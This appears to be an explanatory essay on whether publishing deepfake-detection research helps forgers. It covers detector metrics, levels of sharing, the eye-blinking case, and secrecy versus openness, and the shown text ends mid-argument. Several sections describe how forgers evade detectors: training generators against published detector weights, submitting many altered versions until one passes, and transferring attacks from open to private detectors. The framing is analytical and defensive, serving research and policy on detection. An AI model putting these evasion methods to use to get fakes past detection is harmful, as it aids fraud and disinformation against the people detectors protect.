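# Whether sharing deepfake-detection research weakens detectors, and how far the United States and China can work on detection together

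## What a detector is and what it means to share one

Deepfake detection means working out whether AI made or substantially altered an image, video, voice recording or piece of text. Such material is called synthetic media, and the models and tools that produce it are called generators. "Deepfake" usually means synthetic media that imitates a real person. Plenty of synthetic media is harmless, such as satire, art and film effects, but fraudsters, abusers and propagandists use the same generators. Newsrooms, platforms, banks and governments therefore want detectors, which are programs that can pick out the fakes.

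Academics who build detectors normally publish them. Some people in the field think academics should publish less, because a forger who knows which signs a detector relies on can try to remove them. The disagreement is sharper over sharing between the United States and China, because each government suspects the other of making forgeries. Both debates depend on what a detector consists of, how well it can work, and which parts of it can be shared.

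### How a detector works

To build a detector, a developer gathers items known to be real and items known to come from a generator, labels each one, and uses them to train a neural network, a program that chains together a very large number of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called weights. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US government's standards agency, NIST, calls this supervised learning. The survey also covers other methods, including adapting a large general-purpose model to detection. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out that the task is usually to choose between real and synthetic, even when the training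 data record which generator made each fake.

The network learns to respond to artifacts, the traces that a generator leaves in its output. People can see some of them, such as mismatched earrings or a reflection that is inconsistent with the lighting. Others are statistical, such as an odd distribution of fine detail across an image. Engineers can program a detector to look for a particular artifact, but a network trained on raw pixels learns its own cues, and its developers may be unable to list them. In that case, much of what a forger would want to know is in the weights, and nobody could put all of it in a paper.

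What a network learns depends heavily on its training examples. If the real photographs are sharper than the fakes, or show different subjects, the network can score well by using sharpness or subject alone, without learning anything about synthesis. To reduce this risk, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, derived the text prompt for every fake from a real photograph, so that the real and fake images show similar subjects, and passed both through the same filters. They also kept each photograph and the fakes derived from it together, in either the training set or the test set. Their collection contains 1.43 million real and generated images, with fakes from 42 generators. A collection like that is expensive to make, and its owner can decide whether to share it separately from any decision to share a detector.

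The finished detector gives each new item a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely synthetic". Someone must then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which an item counts as fake. No threshold is right for every purpose. A score may justify sending a video to a human reviewer but be far too weak to support a public accusation, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from Tencent's WeChat AI group.

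People who need to check a suspected deepfake today can pay a commercial service, ask a general AI model that accepts images, or run a free open-source detector themselves. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems of these three kinds on the same 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial services had the best median performance and the open-source detectors the worst, although the best open-source detectors did about as well as the best general models. A hundred images is a small test, and the ranking does not show whether the commercial services did better because their makers keep the weights private or because they have more data and money.

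Watermarks and provenance records are two well-known alternatives to detectors. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output, and a provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited. Both need the cooperation of whoever made the tool. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adding both to its products' images, along with a public page where anyone can check for them. If the page finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because signals can get lost or be stripped out. A forger can also pick a generator that adds neither, and a state-run propaganda team presumably would. That leaves detectors for unmarked material, which is why the argument over secrecy centres on them.

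### How well a detector works

Two numbers describe a detector's performance at any given threshold: the true positive rate, which is the share of fakes it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of real items it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so readers need both to judge a detector.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across its full range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1.0 means that every fake scores higher than every real item.

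A detector can score every fake above every real item and still be useless in practice. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which every fake scores 0.9 and every real item 0.8. The AUC is 100%, but with the threshold at 0.5 the detector calls everything fake and does no better than guessing. A detector with a high AUC can also miss most fakes. Gushchin and colleagues found one with an AUC of about 0.92 on the output of one generator that caught only 35% of those fakes at the standard threshold. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can also mislead. Of the 100 images in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, 79 were fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have been 79% accurate.

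The biggest trap is the base rate, meaning how common fakes are among the items that the detector checks. Write π for that share, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

share of flags that are right = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items would produce mostly false alarms if only 1 in 10,000 items were fake. In a million items, it would catch 90 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 real items. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,089 flags would be correct. For at least half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in every 11,000 real items.

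How rare fakes are depends on where one looks. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which came out of a Facebook competition, suggested that deepfakes might be fewer than one in a million videos. Generators have become much more widespread since then, so that figure is probably too low for many places now. But even where fakes are more common, many flags are still wrong. When Jia and colleagues assume that 1% of items are fake, about 48% of the same detector's flags are right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) also assumed 1%, but used error rates measured on working detectors. Nearly nine in ten alerts from an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several detectors, would have been false. A single detector in the same comparison wrongly flagged real images less than a ninth as often, so more than half of its alerts would have been right.

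The AUC doesn't reflect any of this, because it stays the same whatever the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the share of correct alarms changing more than tenfold when only the base rate changes. It also suggests checking fewer things. If a bank runs its detector only on calls that ask for a large transfer, fakes make up more of what it checks, and a false alarm means one call back to the customer. So a detector that would be useless for scanning a whole platform can still help a fact-checker with one suspicious video. Scanning a platform and checking a single video also reveal very different amounts about the detector to outsiders.

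### What there is to share

"Sharing a detector" can mean sharing any of several things. The least is the idea behind it, for instance that faked faces blink implausibly. A paper adds the full method and the results, which is often enough for a well-equipped laboratory to rebuild the detector. The code saves the laboratory that work, and the training data lets it train a detector close to the original. Anyone who has the trained weights and the code can run the detector on their own computer as often as they like, without being monitored. The owner can also keep all of this private and let users submit items and receive scores. Or the owner can release only single verdicts, such as that a certain video of a minister is fake.

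Developers often share these parts separately. When the non-profit TrueMedia.org wound down, its *Open source release* (2025) put its detection models and the code for its whole platform under a licence that lets anyone use them, even commercially. But the organisation gave the trained weights for its detectors only to applicants it had vetted.

A forger can learn something from even a single verdict. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) ranks the ways of acting on a verdict by how much they reveal. Removing or labelling a post at once reveals the most, since the uploader sees exactly which item failed. Acting later against an account, without saying which post was the reason, reveals little, and publishing only totals reveals nothing. Explaining how the detection worked reveals still more, but leaving the explanation out can make the public less willing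 to believe the verdict.

The same paper sorts detectors into five levels of exposure, which is how much outsiders can learn about them. From most exposed to least, they are:

| Exposure level | What outsiders get | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The full design and the weights | Everything, including how it scores any item they try in private |
| Open access queries | Nearly unlimited answers about items they choose | Which of their own items pass, and with enough tries roughly where the line lies; the inner workings stay hidden |
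| Public untrained model | A full description without the weights | The method and the kind of artifact it targets; a copy that they train themselves will make somewhat different mistakes |
| Controlled access service | Answers for approved users only, often a limited number | Approved users learn the verdicts on what they submit; others learn little unless an account or the code leaks |
| Private use | Nothing | Nothing, including whether the detector exists |

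Security researchers use a coarser distinction for the same cases. A white-box attacker has the trained model, while a black-box attacker has to work from the detector's answers or from a substitute model.

The ranking rates a complete published description as exposing a detector less than unlimited queries with no description. The reasoning is that few forgers have the data, computing power and skill to rebuild a detector from a paper, whereas almost anyone can keep uploading files to see what gets through. That is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Leibowicz and colleagues drew up the framework at the end of 2020 after three workshops with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human-rights work.

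The levels also differ in how much control the owner keeps after sharing, which matters as much as their order. The owner of a controlled service can close an account with unusual activity. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, and an owner who gives them to a trusted partner cannot tell whether an intruder has since broken into the partner's computers.

A detector's exposure also depends on how it is used. Experts who examine a few videos that could affect millions of lives can restrict access to their tools tightly. A platform that checks every upload may run its detector billions of times, and if it removes or labels what it catches, anyone, including a forger, can upload a video to see whether it gets caught.

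### Publishing, sharing with partners, and building together

Publishing a detector gives forgers the same access as fact-checkers, and the decision is permanent if the detector is published as a file. Another way to publish a detector is open query access, where people can use it without receiving the file. For example, the DeepFake-o-Meter, which the University at Buffalo introduced in *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), lets anyone submit a picture, video or recording and see the results from several detectors, and the university could shut it down at any time.

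When owners share with chosen partners, they decide who gets access. Google does this with the checker for its SynthID watermark. Early testers and journalists who verify footage get a dedicated dashboard, while everyone else can ask Google's Gemini assistant to check an image, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. Governments also share data and expertise this way. Britain gave participants in a 2024 detection challenge a platform with about two million real and synthetic items, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* (2025). The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026) reports that Britain brought together more than 350 people for four days in early 2026, including participants from INTERPOL and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking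 countries.

Joint development reveals more than sharing a finished detector. Besides learning what the detector does, a partner who helps build it learns which fakes the other side has collected, which methods the other side tried and dropped, and which fakes still get past the detector. A forger would most like to know the last of these. How much this matters depends on what the partners are building. The UK government reports that its Home Office has worked with other departments, the Alan Turing Institute, companies and academics on a common framework for testing detectors against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. Partners can build such a test without sharing any detector's weights.

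The United States and China already have some common measures for scoring detectors. At a workshop of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Li Wenyu of the Chinese research institute CAICT presented accuracy and AUC as standard measures, according to ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024). NIST uses the same two. Engineers in the two countries could therefore compare scores without revealing how their detectors work, if they trusted each other's tests.

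Whether they should go beyond that depends on two questions. The first is whether sharing weakens detectors and, if so, by how much and which kinds of sharing do it. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) warns that attackers will use public benchmarks and models to remove the cues that detectors rely on. The second is what the answer means for two rival states that both need working detectors and each count the other among the likely forgers.

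## The case for keeping detection methods secret

The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that forgers can read detection research too. Publishing a detector either reveals the artifact it looks for or releases a trained model that responds to it. People who build generators then remove the artifact, or train a generator until the detector no longer flags its output. The detector misses the new fakes, the developer looks for another artifact, and the cycle repeats. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who has built deepfake detectors since 2018, told the US Congress that attackers seem to have the advantage. In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) wrote that they can adjust a generator whenever someone publishes a new detection method.

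The more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily forgers can circumvent it. Leibowicz and colleagues named this problem the detection dilemma. It is a dilemma because journalists and human-rights groups also need to check videos, and they cannot use a detector that one company keeps to itself.

Many security researchers distrust this reasoning, which they call "security through obscurity". They think it is better to publish a weakness so that someone can fix it. Leibowicz and colleagues reply that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of obscurity. Fraud prevention does seem the closer comparison. Publishing a flaw in a web browser lets the browser's maker repair it, which makes users safer. But a detector works by exploiting a flaw in a generator, so publishing that flaw helps the generator's maker repair it.

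### How a detector can train a generator

A forger who has a trained detector doesn't need to know which artifact it responds to in order to train a generator against it. Some generators already learn from a detector's scores. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network generates images and a second, called the discriminator, scores them as real or fake. The training program works out which small changes to the generator's weights would make its images score as more real, and makes those changes. It also keeps retraining the discriminator, so the standard rises.

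A forger can use a published detector to train an image generator, as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network. This is much easier with the detector's weights, because a program can then calculate how a slight change anywhere in the image would affect the score. A forger who lacks the weights gets only one result from each attempt. A better detector also gives forgers more to learn from, which is why Leibowicz and colleagues warn that skilled forgers can use new detectors to make synthetic media more realistic.

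Not every generator learns this way. Lyu used software without a GAN to make a deepfake of a congressman for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2019. The maker of such a tool would have to add a detector deliberately. But some people evidently want to fool detectors. In 2020 Lyu wrote, in Scientific American's *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*, that the first deepfakes were meant only to fool human eyes, but that techniques for fooling detection programs had since appeared.

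Publishing one detector may also weaken others that their owners have kept private. Networks trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Neekhara (2021) pointed out in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* that a forger could therefore practise on an open-source detector and then try the result on a secret one. How often this works has to be measured, but if it works often, a laboratory that publishes its detector is making a decision on behalf of everyone else in the field.

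Leibowicz and colleagues use invented characters to show how public detectors could end up helping people make harmful fakes. A researcher trains a generator against every public detector and publishes it to advance the science. A student who wants funnier videos adds the code to a free video editor. A propagandist and a school bully, neither of whom could have built the generator, can then make fakes that get past all of those detectors. Only the researcher needs any expertise, and the researcher need not mean any harm.

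### The eye-blinking detector

Lyu's own first deepfake detector stopped working soon after the method was published. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) described how to detect fake videos by checking whether the person blinks. The paper was posted on 7 June 2018, and The Register's *The eyes have it* (2018) reported it to a general audience a week later. People blink about 17 times a minute on average. Faces in the deepfakes of the time blinked much less, because the generators were trained on published photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes shut.

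The detector located the eyes in each frame and used a neural network to judge whether they were open or closed. The group could then compare the blinking rate with the normal human range. Lyu reported a detection rate of over 95% in *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*. Li and colleagues put their code online, but copyright kept them from releasing most of the training data.

Lyu never expected the method to last. He wrote in the same essay that forgers could add blinking by training on images of closed eyes or on video. In August 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that his group already had a more effective technique, which he would not describe yet. "We have a little advantage over the forgers right now," he said, a remark that Naked Security's *DARPA takes aim at deepfake forgeries* repeated. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the programme behind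 this work. According to TechSpot, the group had made about 50 fake videos and found that older forensic methods worked on them only some of the time, so a new method was worth protecting.

Accounts differ on how fast the forgers caught up. Later in 2018 the Daily American reported that the blinking test was already falling behind. In 2019, however, Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research still expected the fix to come, telling a workshop recorded in National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019) that developers would probably produce better deepfakes now that people knew about the missing blinks. By June 2019 Lyu wrote, in an essay that The Good Men Project republished, that the latest deepfakes had "adapted". A crude deepfake in March 2022 showed Ukraine's president blinking as he told his people to surrender to Russia.

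This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it seems. None of these accounts identifies a forger who read the paper and changed a generator because of it. A face that never blinks looks strange to ordinary viewers, so generator makers had a reason to fix the problem even without a published detector. They might also have started training on video to get more natural movement, which would have produced blinking too. Publication may well have sped up the fix, but the timing alone can't show by how much.

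The blinking cue was also unusually easy to reveal because it could be stated in a newspaper headline. Once the idea was public, withholding the code or the weights would have protected nothing. A forger can do much less with a paper about a detector that learned its own cues.

In 2018, Lyu said he would hold off on publishing "at least for a little bit". By June 2019 he was describing a newer method in public, though it is unclear whether this was the one he had held back. He now runs the DeepFake-o-Meter, the public checking site at the University at Buffalo, which he described in 2026 as the only free, open-source platform where ordinary users can test content. His practice fits a policy of taking a head start and then publishing.

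### Who has held detectors back

Facebook made a similar choice in 2020, at the end of its public detection contest. The rules required the winner, Selim Seferbekov, to release his detector. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said the company's engineers would probably borrow ideas from it but would not run the same software on the platform. *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020) attributes this partly to a wish to stop people from learning how to trick the system.

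Facebook already used its own detector, Engadget reported, and Schroepfer presented the contest as a way to give the whole industry a basic capability. VentureBeat reported that Facebook would use the findings to improve its private detector. Academic partners tested the winning models for vulnerabilities before Facebook made them public (Meta AI, 2020). Still, most of the useful ideas went from the public detectors into the private one. That arrangement suits a large company, but it depends on other people continuing to publish.

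Companies also keep their software private for commercial reasons, so a company's decision to withhold a detector is not strong evidence that disclosure is dangerous. Schroepfer gave the risk of trickery as only part of the explanation. The contest's winning detector was also right just 65% of the time on hidden test videos, which would have been reason enough not to rely on it.

University laboratories have less of a commercial motive for secrecy, but at least one has also kept part of its work private. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped build a detector for fakes of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. It learns 780 features of how he speaks and moves his face and body, such as a lopsided smile, and flags videos that don't match. It was right every time in the group's own tests. The group published the method in a scientific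 journal but withheld the code, hoping to slow the improvement of generators, according to Communications of the ACM. TrueMedia.org published its code but restricted access to its trained weights.

DARPA has since moved towards openness. In March 2024, as the successor to the programme behind Lyu's early work was ending, the agency announced a catalogue of open-source detection tools and invited companies and academics to build on them (DARPA, 2024).

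### Trying until something passes

A forger can also beat a detector without knowing how it works, by submitting altered versions of a fake until one gets through. Leibowicz and colleagues give the example of a detector that is 99.9% accurate, which a forger with unlimited tries would beat after about 1,000 attempts on average.

The figure follows from a simple model. Let p be the chance that any one version passes, here 0.001, and suppose that each try is independent of the others. The average number of tries before the first success is 1/p, or 1,000. The chance that the detector catches all of n versions is (1 − p)^n, so

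chance that at least one of n versions passes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the result for this detector and for a weaker one that misses one fake in ten.

| Versions tried | Detector misses 1 in 1,000 | Detector misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

This is a good argument for limiting how many queries each person can make, though a limit mainly protects a detector that is already very good. With a cap of 50 queries, a forger has only a 5% chance of getting a fake past the stronger detector, but will probably beat the weaker one within ten tries. The cap also has to apply to people instead of accounts, because 20 accounts with 50 queries each add up to 1,000 tries.

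The formula assumes that each try is independent, but versions of one fake resemble each other. If the detector caught the first because of some artifact, it will probably catch the second for the same reason. In an extreme case, one fake in 1,000 gets through in every version and all the others fail in every version. The average pass rate is still 0.001, but a forger with a typical fake could try a million versions without success. More generally, if some fakes pass more easily than others, the average chance of success within a given number of tries is lower than the formula gives.

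The formula assumes that the forger makes changes blindly, but a real attacker can learn from each answer, especially if the detector returns a detailed score and not just "real" or "fake". Neekhara observed that the attacks known in 2021 for people without the trained model needed many queries and a score for every frame, and argued that an owner could easily block them by limiting queries and hiding the scores. The owner can also notice a burst of near-identical uploads and close the account, or retrain the detector partway through. The true number could therefore be lower or higher than 1,000, but a very low miss rate is still little protection if the forger gets unlimited attempts.

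### What using a detector gives away

A platform that immediately labels or removes fakes lets forgers test their work by posting it, even if the platform keeps the detector's weights private. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore treat fast action on individual posts as equivalent to letting anyone query the detector.

One scale ranks responses to deepfakes by how strong a signal they give forgers, from immediate action down to publishing only totals. A delayed label still ranks as a strong signal, as does a newspaper's public debunking or a court case that uses the fake as evidence, because the forger learns which item was detected. In an accompanying hypothetical scenario, Twitter runs 15 detectors to estimate how much synthetic media is circulating and takes no action against anyone, so forgers have nothing to learn from.

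Delaying each answer helps because it slows a forger's trial and error. A forger who waits ten seconds for each answer can get through 1,000 tries in under three hours. If each answer takes a day, and the forger needs it before making the next version, the same work takes almost three years. Posting all 1,000 versions at once would avoid the wait but would be much easier to notice.

Delaying the label on a fake protects the detector, but the fake stays in circulation and can harm the people the detector is supposed to help. The paper's scenarios include a bully who doesn't mind if the platform eventually removes a video, as long as classmates have a few hours to see it, and a market manipulator who needs to fool automated trading programs for only a fraction of a second.

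When a fact-checker explains that the shadows in a video fall the wrong way, the forger also learns what to correct. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that each use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, particularly against forgers who can do their own research. They therefore recommend using the best detectors sparingly.

At the September 2019 hearing, Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, said that operators of disinformation campaigns also become more sophisticated once investigators detect their techniques. But she welcomed publicly exposing such campaigns, because it makes them more expensive to run. Her point applies to deepfake detectors as well, because a forger who has to replace a generator after every exposure loses time and money, even if the next fake gets through.

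### Which forgers secrecy stops

Leibowicz and colleagues divide forgers into people who can do original research, people who can adapt other people's code, and people who use ready-made apps. If academics stopped publishing their best trained detectors, the first group might still steal them or build their own versions. Secrecy would mainly hinder the other two groups. People who adapt code would have no detector-beating code to add to their apps, so the people who use those apps wouldn't get it either.

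How much that is worth depends on how many forgers of each kind there are and how much harm each kind does. The paper has no figures for either and leaves the choice to the reader. Someone who believes there are many such propagandists and bullies may accept slower and less open research in exchange. The groups are also likely to change. Leibowicz and colleagues expected malicious fakes to require less and less skill as research turned into consumer products, and the skill needed to rebuild a detector from a paper may fall too.

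They also doubt that governments could impose secrecy by law, citing past attempts to restrict the distribution of strong encryption software. Withholding detection methods would have to be a norm among researchers, and one laboratory that ignored it could undo much of the benefit.

A state is the hardest opponent for this policy. One of the paper's invented characters runs technology for a secret military intelligence organisation that employs first-rate researchers. When an academic publishes a detector without its weights, her team trains a private copy and uses it to test fakes before releasing them. The copy makes somewhat different mistakes from the one a platform trains, so the platform still catches some of her fakes, but far fewer than before. If the method were unpublished, her team would at least have to work it out itself.

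She can also target unpublished detectors. In another scenario, she steals a New York Times reporter's password to a private detection service run by Google and uses it to test a planned campaign. Google notices the sudden jump in queries and locks the account. It could not have done so if she had stolen a copy of the detector's weights.

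## The case for publishing detection methods

Secrecy protects a detector only until the secret gets out. An intruder can steal the weights, and a well-funded forger can often work out the method. Cryptographers had the same worry long before deepfakes, so they designed ciphers that stay safe even after the enemy learns how they work. People who favour publishing detection research think engineers should build detectors the same way.

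### Does a detector have a key?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause its users no trouble if the enemy stole it. Everything about the cipher could be public except the key, a short secret that the users can change. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the modern preference for openness in computer security back to this principle. Kerckhoffs still relied on secrecy, but only for something easy to replace. Users can change a stolen key the same afternoon, but if their safety depends on a secret design and a spy copies it, they have to replace every machine.

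A detector's owner can publish the method and keep the weights private, but private weights don't protect a detector as well as a secret key protects a cipher. Knowing a cipher's design doesn't help anyone guess the key, which is a random number, whereas a forger who knows a detector's design can train a copy with some of the same blind spots. To replace the weights, the owner has to train the detector again, and the new one may share many of the old one's mistakes.

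*Increased security through open source* (2008) notes that a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing in Kerckhoffs's day, and raises the question of whether his principle applies to both. Kerckhoffs himself didn't have to decide whether it covered something like a detector's weights. A laboratory that publishes its paper but keeps its weights secret follows the principle only if the principle covers design alone.

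Engineers can also give a detector a secret that works more like a key. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) had a detector use a secret random selection from a large set of possible image measurements. They assumed that the attacker knew everything else, including the training data, but couldn't submit images to the detector and see the answers.

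*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) tested random feature selection on neural networks that detect ordinary edits such as resizing. In one test, the attacker knew the network completely and altered resized images to fool it. A detector retrained on all 1,728 of the network's measurements caught 0.6% of the altered images. With 30 secretly chosen measurements, it caught about 43%, and its accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 98% to 97%.

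That is a large gain for a small drawback, but more than half the attacks still succeeded, a failure rate nobody would accept in a cipher. In another test, a retrained detector caught 82% of the attacked images without a key, and adding the key didn't raise that figure.

Watermarks do have proper keys. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes that the provider of a text generator mark its output with two keys, one that the public can check for and one that stays private. By checking for both, the provider can catch most texts forged to pass the public check. Most providers still keep their watermark detectors entirely private for fear of helping attackers. Security also depends on keeping the private key secret. *SPRINT* (2025) makes no security claim if an attacker obtains the secret it uses to trace images to their generators.

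Supporters of secrecy can fairly argue that a detector without a good key has to hide its design instead. Hall and colleagues accept that concealing how a well-designed system works may make it harder to attack, but they object to concealment as the main defence because it gives the owner a false sense of security.

### More people looking for faults

Outsiders often find faults that a detector's developers have missed, but they need something to test. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found that detectors that did well in controlled tests faltered in realistic conditions. The main obstacle to a fuller test was that so many developers had not published their code or weights. Other groups publish so that people can check and extend their work. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) came with code and six detectors, on the grounds that open work on defences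 serves the public.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, used game theory to examine who finds a system's faults. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and a closed system takes more effort than an open one. If examining a closed system takes $5,000 worth of work, and a fault would earn an honest researcher $2,000 and a criminal $50,000, only the criminal will examine it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers and realistic rewards, a criminal is more likely to find a fault first in a closed system than in an open one.

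The proof assumes that the owner can fix what honest researchers report. Software companies usually can, but a detector may miss an entire family of fakes. Its owner then has to collect examples and retrain it, which may not fully solve the problem. Openness therefore helps detectors less than it helps software. It also does little for a detector that nobody studies or maintains, a limit that the security specialist Bruce Schneier has noted for open-source software.

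A recent ranking of audio detectors suggests that keeping them up to date matters a great deal. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting the company's own product, reports that ten open-source detectors scored between 48% and 70% on an outside leaderboard. Pella Research's detector scored about 96%, and Neural Defend's made about one-sixtieth as many errors as Pella's. Four of the ten open-source detectors had been trained on a collection from 2019, and the paper attributes the gap to out-of-date training data.

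This supports secrecy in one way, because it shows that outsiders can compare commercial products with open ones on a common test. But other researchers can't learn from a score how to build a better detector. Leibowicz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to withholding, warn that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances.

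### Who gets to use a detector

If a detector's weights are published, journalists and human-rights groups can run it without asking permission. Human-rights groups need detectors partly because people accused of abuses can dismiss genuine footage as fake.

Leibowicz and colleagues would rather give such users access through trusted intermediaries. A non-profit would vet newsrooms, pass on funding, and provide a limited service. The most harmful cases would go to experts with better detectors. Intermediaries that vetted people carelessly could lose their own access. The group admits that this might work well in wealthy countries and leave people in poorer ones with very little, unless someone pays for vetting, training and staff there too. The group also doesn't settle who should choose the users.

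The strongest objection is that making detectors free could make them worse for everyone. If publication lets forgers beat a detector, a newsroom in a poor country gains nothing by downloading it, and might trust a fake that passes. Leibowicz and colleagues consider this plausible, though they still want to make access fairer. But many forgers use ready-made apps and never test their work against a detector. A free detector may still catch their fakes long after a state's technicians have learned to beat it. Without free detectors, a newsroom that no intermediary has vetted has no protection from either group.

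Openness also matters to people who never run a detector but have to decide whether to believe its results. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises advice, drawn from Facebook's detection contest, that the public should have access to detection results along with explanations of the research. Hall and colleagues argue more broadly that people have more reason to trust technologies they don't understand and can't avoid, such as banking systems, if independent experts can inspect them.

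If a prosecutor relies on a detector's score to show that a recording is genuine, the defence will want to know how often the detector is wrong about similar recordings. A defence expert can't check that without access to the detector. A judge could let the expert examine it in confidence, so a single trial wouldn't require publication. Voters who hear that a video of a candidate is fake have no such procedure, and must take the word of whoever owns the detector.

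### What forgers and defenders learn from a paper

The gains from openness depend on publication helping defenders more than forgers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare how much publication helps each side. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator. Some critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software faults after warning the company responsible. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

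Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. For a detector paper, the answer depends on which artifact the detector looks for. Anyone could see that early deepfakes didn't blink, but a faint statistical trace might take a skilled laboratory months to find. A state with its own researchers might find it, but most fraudsters wouldn't. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a rival laboratory will publish soon, because every researcher could say the same. They tell researchers to ask instead which policy they would want the whole field to follow.

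Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps skilled people who were close to finding it, code helps people who couldn't write it themselves, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. This applies to both defenders and attackers. Published weights save both a small newsroom and a small-time forger the cost of training a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, can sometimes be used for an attack.

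Finally, publication helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. With software they usually can, because a company can often fix a fault within weeks, the fix removes the fault completely, and users receive it automatically. But much AI misuse exploits people's habits, which a software update cannot change. In a case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice.

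Shevlane and Dafoe see two problems with relying on detectors. Forgers can train generators to evade a detector. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, found that articles its detector had missed were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Detectors can also be impractical. To catch the fake executive, someone might have had to monitor phone calls, pay for a lot of computing, and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software faults does.

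Shevlane and Dafoe draw that conclusion about AI research in general, and most of their examples are generators. Publishing a detector gives defenders a remedy they can use the same day, while publishing a generator gives forgers a tool and leaves defenders to look for a remedy. Detection research should therefore do better on the last question than most AI research. It does worse where forgers can easily turn the detector against its users, and Shevlane and Dafoe count the Grover result as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

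Their framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. These benefits could make a paper worth publishing even if it slightly helps forgers.

### The price of opacity

Hiding a program that sorts people or items into classes can make it less accurate, even if nobody steals it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues proved this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) for cases such as bank loans, where applicants change their behaviour to get approved. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with showing it first.

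Call the bank's rule f and the applicants' guess at the rule g. Write err(f, g) for the share of decisions the bank gets wrong when it uses f and applicants try to satisfy g. If the bank publishes its rule, the guess is correct and the error is err(f, f). Then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose honest score is at least 50, but any applicant can add up to 10 points with tricks such as holding several credit cards. The bank expects this and sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone between 50 and 59 raises their score to 60 and passes. Nobody below 50 can reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

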